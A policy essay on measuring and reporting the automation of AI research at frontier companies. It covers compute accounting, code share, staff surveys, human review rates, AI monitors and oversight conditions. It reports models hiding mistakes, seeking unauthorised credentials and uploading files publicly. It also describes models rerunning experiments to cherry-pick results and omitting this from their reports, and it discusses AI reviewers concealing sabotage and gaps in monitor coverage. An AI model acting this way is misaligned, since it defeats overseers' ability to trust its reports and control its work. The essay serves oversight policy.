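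Most of this is an argument against publishing the metrics rather than collecting them. The quarterly filings would be confidential, apart from the safety summaries and the combined yearly report, so a government could require them without making companies publish the figures that matter most to competitors. Confidentiality does not resolve whether the metrics are mature enough to require.

The most immediate obstacle to a reporting law is President Trump. He has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Truthout. If he vetoed a reporting law, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, but their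 support is far from a guarantee of the votes needed for an override.

The administration's position is less consistent than these statements suggest. It has restricted models itself, and *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers when the October disclosure framework appeared. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The government would find it hard to warn China about an incident at an American laboratory if the laboratory had no duty to report it.

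A state could act sooner. California already receives summaries about the internal use of models, and its legislature could add a question about how much research those models do. The FRONTIER Act could prevent this. Saxena reports, citing the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, that the act would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. If the federal version left out the internal-use summaries, the government would have less information about automated research than California has now.

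## What company records of AI use can show

A reporting law would have to specify which figures companies must supply. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and pick out four that governments could collect confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

| Group | Metrics | Suggested for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on AI systems | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI systems, people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; falls in the compute needed for a given score | None |
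| Surveys of staff | AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | Researchers' time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Subversion attempts |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; division of compute; compute's share of R&D spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Division of compute; compute's share of spending |

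All four are commercially sensitive, and reports of subversion attempts could also worry customers.

Some of the 14 would require new tests or new tracking, but companies already hold much of the rest. METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what the company supplied, which includes headcount, training compute, counts of lines of code, staff surveys by team and spending on AI agents over time. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore know that these records exist but know little about their contents.

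### Where the compute goes

Frontier developers divide their compute between training, experiments, serving customers and running models for their own staff (internal inference). Chan and colleagues propose that companies report each use separately, counting the work of coding and research agents as internal inference. Developers probably already track compute closely because it is expensive. To sort it by use, they could run one program to label each job on a computing cluster and another to label agents' logs by the kind of work the agents did.

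If internal inference takes a growing share of the total, staff are probably giving AI more of their work. But internal inference can also grow because the company has grown or because a new model needs more computation for each answer. Both would probably raise customers' use too, so internal inference that grows much faster than customers' use is better evidence of automation.

Even this comparison depends on business conditions. A company short of chips might ration its own researchers to serve paying customers, and the share of its compute used internally would fall even if agents still did most of the research. More efficient software could also let agents do the same work with half the compute. An agency would therefore need to know the amounts of compute used as well as the shares.

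It would also need a rule for reinforcement learning, because the attempts a model generates during this training are technically inference. If one company counted them as internal inference and another as training, the first would seem far more automated.

Like IFP, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) favours a more direct measure, which separates compute for experiments that people designed and coded from compute for those that AI models designed and coded. Many experiments would be hard to label, though, because a person had the idea and a model wrote the code.

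Outsiders can estimate roughly how companies divide their compute from what they spend, but not the details. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024, so an agency would probably have to promise confidentiality to get more detailed records.

### Compute's share of spending

Companies could report compute's share of R&D spending with very little extra work, because they already separate compute from salaries in their accounts. Tax rules also give them a common definition of R&D. The calculation is

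compute's share = R&D compute costs / total R&D costs

A hypothetical company spends $600 million on compute for R&D, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else, so compute makes up 60% of its R&D spending. The next year it spends $900 million on compute and the same on the rest, which raises compute's share to 69%. AI systems may have taken over work that people used to do, but to find out, the agency would have to ask what the extra $300 million bought.

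| | First year | Second year, if agents still use 10% of compute | Second year, if agents use 30% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $600 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Compute for internal AI agents | $60 million | $90 million | $270 million |
| Compute for everything else | $540 million | $810 million | $630 million |
| Agent compute per dollar of staff costs | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.90 |

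If agents still use 10% of the compute, $270 million of the new spending went elsewhere, and a bigger training run may explain the increase. If agents use 30%, the company is spending four and a half times as much on them as before, and automation is the more likely explanation. But the company might instead have run thousands of agents through safety tests before a release, or let badly designed agents repeat failed work all night.

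Prices can also change the share. If chips became 50% more expensive, the company would pay $900 million for the computing it used to get for $600 million, and it would report 69% even though its research had not changed. If inference became cheaper instead, agents could do twice as much work for the same $60 million, and the share would stay the same. Asking for chip-hours as well as dollars would deal with both problems.

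Growth in a company's overall spending can completely hide automation. If the company raised its staff costs to $450 million and its other costs to $150 million while spending the $900 million on compute, compute would still be 60% of its spending, even if the compute used by agents had grown from $60 million to $270 million.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls for data that divide R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labour. These data would immediately distinguish the two versions of the second year. They would also help resolve a dispute about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from its use of AI. METR attributed about 80% to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them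 more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone increases it by only 46%. An agency that knew how much work AI agents did, but not how much compute the experiments used, could easily credit the agents with progress that came from extra compute.

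### Researchers and their time

A company might need fewer researchers if AI replaced them, so Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and seniority, leaving out staff who build products on finished models or work in sales, marketing and law. Personnel departments have these numbers, and outsiders can estimate some of them from LinkedIn. A company could also report how much its researchers' performance varies, using salaries or compute budgets as a rough guide. If the gap widens, it might be because some researchers use AI better than others.

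Headcount, however, is a poor warning sign of automation. It falls when a company loses funding or changes strategy. It can also rise during automation, because people become more valuable as long as some essential step still needs them. OpenAI's staff has kept growing while its models have taken on more of the work. An agency that relied on layoffs as a signal could miss automation until it was nearly complete.

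Researchers' daily work would probably change earlier. Chan and colleagues suggest software that watches a researcher's screen and uses AI to categorize the activity, for example as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI assistants or reviewing their output. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each category. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation, though it could also result from a change in the company's priorities.

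The software would miss an idea that came to someone on a walk, and it can't measure how hard a person is concentrating. Many researchers would also dislike being tracked. A company could reduce the intrusion by tracking a random sample of staff for a week each quarter and deleting everything except the totals.

Agents' logs can also show how long agents wait for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that people are holding up much of the work. A sharp fall in waiting could mean that agents had become more independent, or that staff had started approving agents' requests without reading them.

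Time records would help a government interpret the imagined company's accounts. If spending on agents' compute rose from $60 million to $270 million while the share of researchers' time spent directing and reviewing agents rose from 10% to 40%, the agents would almost certainly be doing research. If that share had not changed, the agents might be doing something else, such as safety tests, or they might be doing research with much less supervision, which would worry the government more. The government would need measures of human review to distinguish these two cases.

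### The share of code that AI writes

The best-known measure of automation is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Some tools make this share fairly easy to collect by labeling their own work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a line naming the model to the changes it helps write. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked 200 public code submissions and found that the model named in the description matched the underlying records 96% to 99% of the time. Labels work less well when a person rewrites half of what the model produced.

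The share of code attributed to AI also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines that went into its production code in May 2026. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated.

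AI can write a high share of a company's code even when people write as much as before. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 and AI adds 400, AI writes 80% of the code and the company gets five times as much code as before. AI also writes 80% if the engineer now writes 20 lines and AI writes the other 80, but then the total amount of code stays the same.

Anthropic's figures are closer to the first case than the second. If Claude wrote at least 80% of the code after output per engineer rose eightfold, the code people wrote themselves could still be up to 1.6 times the old total. Given the gaps in the company's tracking, people's own output may well have fallen, but the published figures don't show that it did.

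They also do not show that the additional code was worth much. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about the eightfold rise described a limit similar to Amdahl's law. If other necessary work had taken half of engineers' time, faster coding could at most have doubled their output. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that engineers were producing code they would not previously have bothered with, or that code needed less of the other work than before.

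An agency should therefore ask for the total amount of code as well as AI's share of it, preferably with separate figures for research code. These figures still would not show who chooses the experiments, because people could choose all of them even at a company where AI writes all the code.

### What staff report

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that accounts and logs don't record. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes each kind of task, how many hours it saves them and how far it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. By comparing teams' answers, an agency might learn whether AI was helping safety research as much as work on more capable models.

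A separate survey would cover high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model. When staff signed off on a decision, they would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial the AI had been and describe how they had supervised it. This could reveal a model's influence over research that people still formally control. But managers may be reluctant to admit that they followed a model's advice, and a company would first have to list which decisions count as high-stakes.

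Productivity surveys have a poor record. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its claim that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A single answer matters a great deal in small surveys, such as those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had fewer than 20 respondents.

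By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were saying in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

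Part of the problem is that people can take a question about how much AI helps them to be about speed or about value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the time saved overstates the value gained if the researcher would never have spent a week on the chart. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the AI companies, about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

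METR is unsure whether even the lower figures are right. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Its own employees, who knew about earlier research on this kind of error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

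METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or productivity specialists instead of the researchers. An agency could also ask the same questions every quarter. If people always overestimated by about the same factor, the trend in their answers would still be useful.

### Trials of AI tools

The best evidence of how wrong self-reports can be comes from a METR trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. When AI tools were allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

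The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). A survey of the same developers would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

That result is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions, but it is almost no evidence of how much AI helps a frontier laboratory now. The tools were far weaker than today's, and the developers knew their projects unusually well.

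METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) explains why the team no longer trusted the method. AI appeared to cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, but both confidence intervals included zero. The team thought the true benefit was probably larger.

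The trial had run into trouble because some developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer holds back the first five, the trial will show that AI has no effect.

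Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. Company time records would have the same problem.

METR has since given every participant the same task. Its pilot study from November 30, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But because the trial compares two models, it can't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI.

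Another November study, by Hua, found almost no benefit from the same model. The government's export controls made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June, and Hua used this interruption to compare 297 developers who had used the model with 8,908 who had stayed on Opus 4.8. The share of proposed code changes that developers merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that could easily have been chance.

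The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Before Fable 5's release, the developers who later used it were already merging 93% of their changes within a week, so the share had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua examined, developers had merged 95% of the changes themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days before the ban. The study is therefore better evidence about merge rates than about Fable 5. An agency that relied on merge rates might see no change when a company's researchers got a much better model.

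### What developers publish

Developers have begun to publish more about their internal use of AI, though each chooses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues collected the latest figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, gives those from Google and Microsoft.

| Developer | Published figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 90% of code | November 2026 | Code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
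| Anthropic | 26% of AI R&D | August 2026 | Work that Claude "leads", up from under 1% in February |
| Anthropic | About 30,000 agents | August 2026 | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time |
| OpenAI | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday | November 2026 | The company's research organisation |
| Google | 75% of new code | 2026 | Code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30% of code | April 2025 | Some projects |

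These figures cannot be used to rank the companies. Google's figure covers the whole company, most of which does not train AI models. Its rapid rise from just over a quarter of new code in late 2024 to 50% by early 2026, and then to 75%, is more informative. OpenAI's ratio compares hours of work but does not measure how much an agent gets done in a day. Anthropic's count of agents may include many that are waiting for someone to answer them.

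Anthropic's figures alone could support an accurate report that AI does nearly all of the company's research or about a quarter of it, depending on the level of AI involvement counted. The company rates its research on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work is at or above the level "AI collaborates", where AI does large pieces under close human direction, but Claude leads only 26%.

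Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing important decisions, including safety assessments, to agents. The figure alone isn't enough evidence for this, because a model could lead a quarter of the work without approving any releases. They also found, in their own review of public sources, that people still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking if the company applied the same standard both times.

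OpenAI has also reported how fast it runs experiments and how often people have to step in, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Neither company has said at what level of any of these metrics it would limit automation, and none of the metrics measures whether staff still understand the research.

Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, to set up a task force that would quickly write a minimum standard for such reports. It could start with basic definitions, such as who counts as a researcher, what it means for a model to lead a piece of work, and whether an agent counts as working while it waits for a reply.

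## Measuring how much AI work humans review

Records of compute, code and staff time can show how much research AI does, but not whether anyone checks that work. Several proposals would therefore also have companies report on human review. They include the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act and Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal for company filings.

Review matters because an unnoticed fault in one model's training can carry over into the next model. Clymer and colleagues warn that an agent with unintended goals might falsify a safety experiment or hide dangerous material in training data. But companies have a strong reason to cut review because it slows research, as it did in the imagined laboratory with 100 researchers.

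### What counts as review

In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a rule against AI systems improving themselves or other systems without explicit human approval and help. A year later, Clymer and colleagues pointed out that it was still unclear what would make such approval meaningful. An engineer can approve an experiment after reading one paragraph about it or after spending a week trying to reproduce it.

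A company's AI agents might finish 100 experiments in a week. Staff might read AI-written summaries of 90, and also read the code for 40, check the raw results of 15 and rerun 3 with their own code. The company could then report that people had reviewed 90%, 40%, 15% or 3% of the experiments, depending on what it counted as review.

Different checks catch different mistakes. If an agent accidentally tested a model on questions it had been trained on, the summary would show only a high score. Somebody reading the code might notice the overlap. Rerunning the experiment with the same questions would give the same high score, so even the check that takes the most resources can miss a flaw in the design.

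The figure also depends on who reviews the work and when. A company might count the engineer who asked for a change as the reviewer, although a second person would probably be more sceptical. A review may come too late if other experiments have already used the result. The figure also depends on what the company counts, because 100 experiments can involve thousands of code changes and millions of smaller steps. If staff read only the final report of each experiment, they have reviewed every experiment but almost none of the steps. An agency would learn more from separate figures for each kind of review than from a single percentage.

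### The oversight gap

Even an accurate review figure would not show whether there was enough review. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets. A company may also review less than its staff and tools allow, because review costs money or managers neglect it.

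Suppose a company's AI work in one week needs 1,000 hours of review, and staff have time for 800 but do only 500. The gap is 500 hours. The company could close 300 hours of it with its current staff, but for the other 200 it would need more reviewers, better tools or less AI work. In practice nobody knows how many hours the work needs, because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether the need is rising or falling.

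Automation can narrow the gap. When agents write code, people have more time to check it, although the company may use that time for more research instead. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents can also help build better oversight tools. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in a sample week in July, but about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. Safety work includes much more than oversight, but the figures do show that agents were not working only on making models more capable.

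Automation can also widen the gap. Agents produce more work for people to check, and their results may be harder to understand. People who no longer write code or run experiments can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. One employee quoted by Anthropic said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". If models start improving faster, each decision to train a new one matters more. A company with far fewer researchers would also have fewer people who could object to those decisions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

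### Forty thousand changes a day

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that companies report a sampling rate, the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. If a company's agents make 40,000 changes to its code every day and its 200 reviewers can each check 20, they review 4,000 changes, or 10%. If 1% of all changes are faulty, there are 400 faulty changes a day. Reviewers who choose changes at random and catch every fault in the ones they check will find 40 on average, and the other 360 will go unreviewed.

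The company could do better by sending reviewers the changes most likely to be faulty. It could also have an AI reviewer read all 40,000 changes and flag the suspicious ones for people to check.

| How the company chooses 4,000 changes for people to review | Sampling rate | Faults found | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 40 | 360 |
| The riskiest tenth, containing half the faults | 10% | 200 | 200 |
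| Those an AI reviewer flags, containing 90% of the faults | 10% | 360 | 40 |

An agency that knew only the sampling rate could not tell these cases apart. It could also reward rushed reviews. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer with 20 changes can spend 24 minutes on each. If reviewers spent 2.4 minutes on each change, the same staff could look at all 40,000 and the company could report 100%. At that speed, they would have to catch more than a tenth of the faults to do better than careful reviewers choosing at random. The agency should therefore ask how long reviews take and how the company chooses what to review.

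Targeted review shows little about the 36,000 changes that nobody reads. The company with the risk-based system could set aside 400 of its daily reviews for a random sample of those changes. This would let at most about 18 more faults through each day. Over a month, the sample would turn up about 70 faults, enough to estimate to within about 25% how many were getting through unseen.

### When one AI checks another

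At Anthropic, automated systems review far more of the AI agents' work than people do. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action the agents take on the company's main internal platform before it goes ahead. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

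Anthropic could accurately say that it monitors 100% of these actions, or that people see one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Neither figure measures how much of its research is reviewed, because monitors designed to detect dangerous behaviour may not flag a badly designed experiment. Staff also check agents' work as part of their ordinary jobs. For the 26% of research that Claude "leads", a person mainly reviews and approves the finished result, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. How well that figure measures oversight depends heavily on how carefully people review the results.

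An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model whose work it checks, especially if both are the same model. It could also deliberately fail to report bad behaviour. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

A company's report should therefore give separately the shares of work checked by a person directly, by a person relying on an AI summary, by AI alone and by nobody. It should also name the reviewing model, state whether it is related to the model that did the work, and give the share of planted faults it caught in tests. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind past failures. This is useful, but Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the estimate does not show how well Claude catches mistakes made by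 Claude.

### Faults, decisions, permissions and incidents

Sampling rates measure how much review companies do, so an agency would also want to know whether that review works. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies take random samples of AI-produced code, analyses and training logs, and record what review each item received and what faults people found later. If faults became more common while the level of review stayed the same, the work would probably need more oversight.

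Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work is harder. In the risk-based system above, reviewers who caught only 80% of faults would leave 40 in the 4,000 changes they checked, a rate of 1%. The 36,000 unchecked changes would contain 200, a rate of about 0.6%. Review would seem to make things worse because the reviewers had received the riskiest changes. Recent work also looks better than it is because people have had less time to find its faults. Companies' existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones.

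A company makes few high-stakes decisions, so an agency could read each survey answer about AI's part in them instead of relying on an average. It would need to read the answers because a model whose warning led managers to delay a release would also count as involved. Chan and colleagues would worry most if AI's part in major decisions grew while faults in its work became more common.

Companies could also list what AI systems may do without approval, such as changing production code, starting training runs or releasing models. They already have to set these permissions, so writing them down would take little extra work. But a written rule may have many exceptions, or staff may approve every request without reviewing it. Logs could help detect these problems. For example, if people approved most requests for large training runs within five seconds, the approval requirement would provide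 very little oversight. A change to the list would also be a good trigger for a material-change notice, because it has a definite date.

Counts of incidents in which AI acted against its instructions are easy to misread. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. Models had hidden mistakes, sought credentials without authorisation and uploaded files to the public internet, among other things. OpenAI plans to publish such reports regularly, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Scripps News notes that there is no industry-wide standard for these disclosures. Companies could easily disagree about whether an agent tried to sabotage an experiment or just misunderstood its instructions.

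A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more of them. If one company detects 40 of 50 incidents and another detects 10 of 100, the second will seem four times as safe although it has twice as many incidents. A company could roughly correct for this by telling an agent to attempt sabotage and measuring how often its monitors catch the attempts. If they caught 10%, ten detected real incidents might mean that about a hundred occurred. The correction could be badly wrong, though, because an agent acting on instructions may be easier to catch than one acting on its own. An agency that punished high counts would also give companies a reason to stop looking for incidents.

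### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

The test of meaningful oversight that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes includes four conditions:

- People can step in, and do, before the AI's work becomes part of wider research.
- The volume and speed of the work leave a supervisor able to check each automated action properly.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
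- The review rules ensure that people have material control over the AI's autonomous decisions.

At the company with 40,000 daily changes, people might be able to stop any change, but they review only a tenth of them. A regulator could count how often they reject or correct a change. A very low rate might mean that the agents are excellent or that the reviewers are careless, and planting some faults to see whether reviewers catch them would help show which.

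The company would clearly fail the condition on volume, because it would need 2,000 reviewers, ten times as many as it has, to spend 24 minutes on every change. This condition may be impossible for any large developer to meet if it is read strictly. Anthropic's monitor screened a billion decisions in August, and about 1,700 people would have had to work full time that month to look at each one for a second. The regulator would have to define an action as something larger than a single decision, such as a finished code change or a completed experiment.

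It is also unclear what a supervisor would need to "verify" safety, since researchers don't fully understand existing models. It would be more practical to require that the supervisor have access to the code, raw results and agents' logs, and enough compute to repeat an experiment. The condition about material control nearly repeats what the whole test is meant to establish. A regulator could instead ask what happens when nobody answers an agent's request. If the agent may go ahead after an hour without an answer, people have little control over it.

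The blueprint does not specify whether a company must meet every condition. If it must, most frontier developers would probably fail every quarter because of the volume of AI work alone, and the result would stay the same even if their oversight got much worse. Separate results for each condition and each category of research would be more useful.

### If AI makes fewer mistakes

A fall in human review may be harmless if AI becomes reliable enough. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler makes from their code, because compilers rarely get them wrong. If the fault rate in the 40,000 changes fell from 1% to 0.05%, then even with no review, 20 faults a day would pass, compared with 360 now under random review. Anthropic says its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year, and that many of them consider its code about as good as human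 code.

Staff may also correct Claude less because they check its work less closely. Even if the fault rate halved, there would be twice as many faults if the number of changes quadrupled. Some faults are also far more serious than others, and Claude, unlike a compiler, may have goals that lead it to hide them.

Deliberate sabotage would probably be rare, so sampling is a poor way to rule it out. If reviewers check *n* random changes and find no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to check about three million changes. That would take the 200 reviewers 750 days, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. The reviewers would also have to recognise sabotage whenever they saw it.

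The argument for less review is stronger for ordinary mistakes, but a company has to keep checking to know that its fault rate is low. At a fault rate of 0.05%, a company that did 400 random reviews a day would find about six faults a month. If that number rose to 30, the company would know something had gone wrong. If it had stopped reviewing, it might not find out until the faults had affected the next model.

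## Testing whether models can do AI research

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own, but leaves their design to CAISI. The results depend heavily on the design. In one study from autumn 2026, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. In two others, frontier models could not invent a useful training method or write a paper worth publishing.

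### Designing a test

Testing starts with choosing tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided a frontier company's work into more than sixty tasks in six categories, which would help an agency see what its test left out. Among the early engineering tests, RE-Bench consisted of seven machine-learning problems, and MLE-bench used 75 contests from the data science site Kaggle. PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate published research from scratch, using a marking scheme that the papers' authors helped write, according to *Into the Unknown* (2026).

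Scores on such tests have risen quickly. *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary, puts the best MLE-bench score at 64.4% in February 2026, up from 16.9% when the test came out. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce studies from their published code and data, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. A test can't be used to compare new models if they all score nearly 100%. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) therefore wrote tasks whose best possible score is far above what experts achieve.

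The tester also has to limit the time and compute, and the limits can determine whether AI agents or humans score higher. In RE-Bench's original comparison, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

A model only produces text, so the tester needs software, often called a scaffold, that lets the model run code, read the results and keep notes. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that directs the much larger GPT-5.5. Together they did better than GPT-5.5 alone. An agency that tests a model with a poor scaffold could easily underestimate it.

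The tester needs a way to score the model's work, and needs human results to compare it with. The people should have the same tools and limits as the model, which makes the comparison expensive.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well a model chooses and interprets experiments, separately from how well it writes code. They wrote eight tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The model then proposes its next experiment and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

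Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip-hours the model needed to reach it

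The formula uses the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finished with the lower score after 40 hours and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model that was four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another would get 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The multiplier of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

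The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's results vary greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure, but the trend also depends on the measure. If compute is ignored, models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right, because a model that matches an expert in half the time may improve little in the time that remains.

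The transcripts also show a weakness in how models judge results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

An AI labeller found nothing truly new in 540 of the models' final submissions, which mostly tuned or combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained nothing truly new either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. The tasks reward competent, ordinary research, so TasteVal can't show whether a model would have the rare idea that changes a field.

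### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access.

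On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it also made training much slower. After adjusting for this and leaving out improvements that broke the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this remaining gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own reports made the results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckier results, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. An agency would therefore need to do its own rerun of a model's final method, with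 new random settings, before accepting any gain.

Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate experiment where it had the full text. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty. These results cover only one technique, and a model might do much better or worse on another.

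### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could handle a whole research project. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

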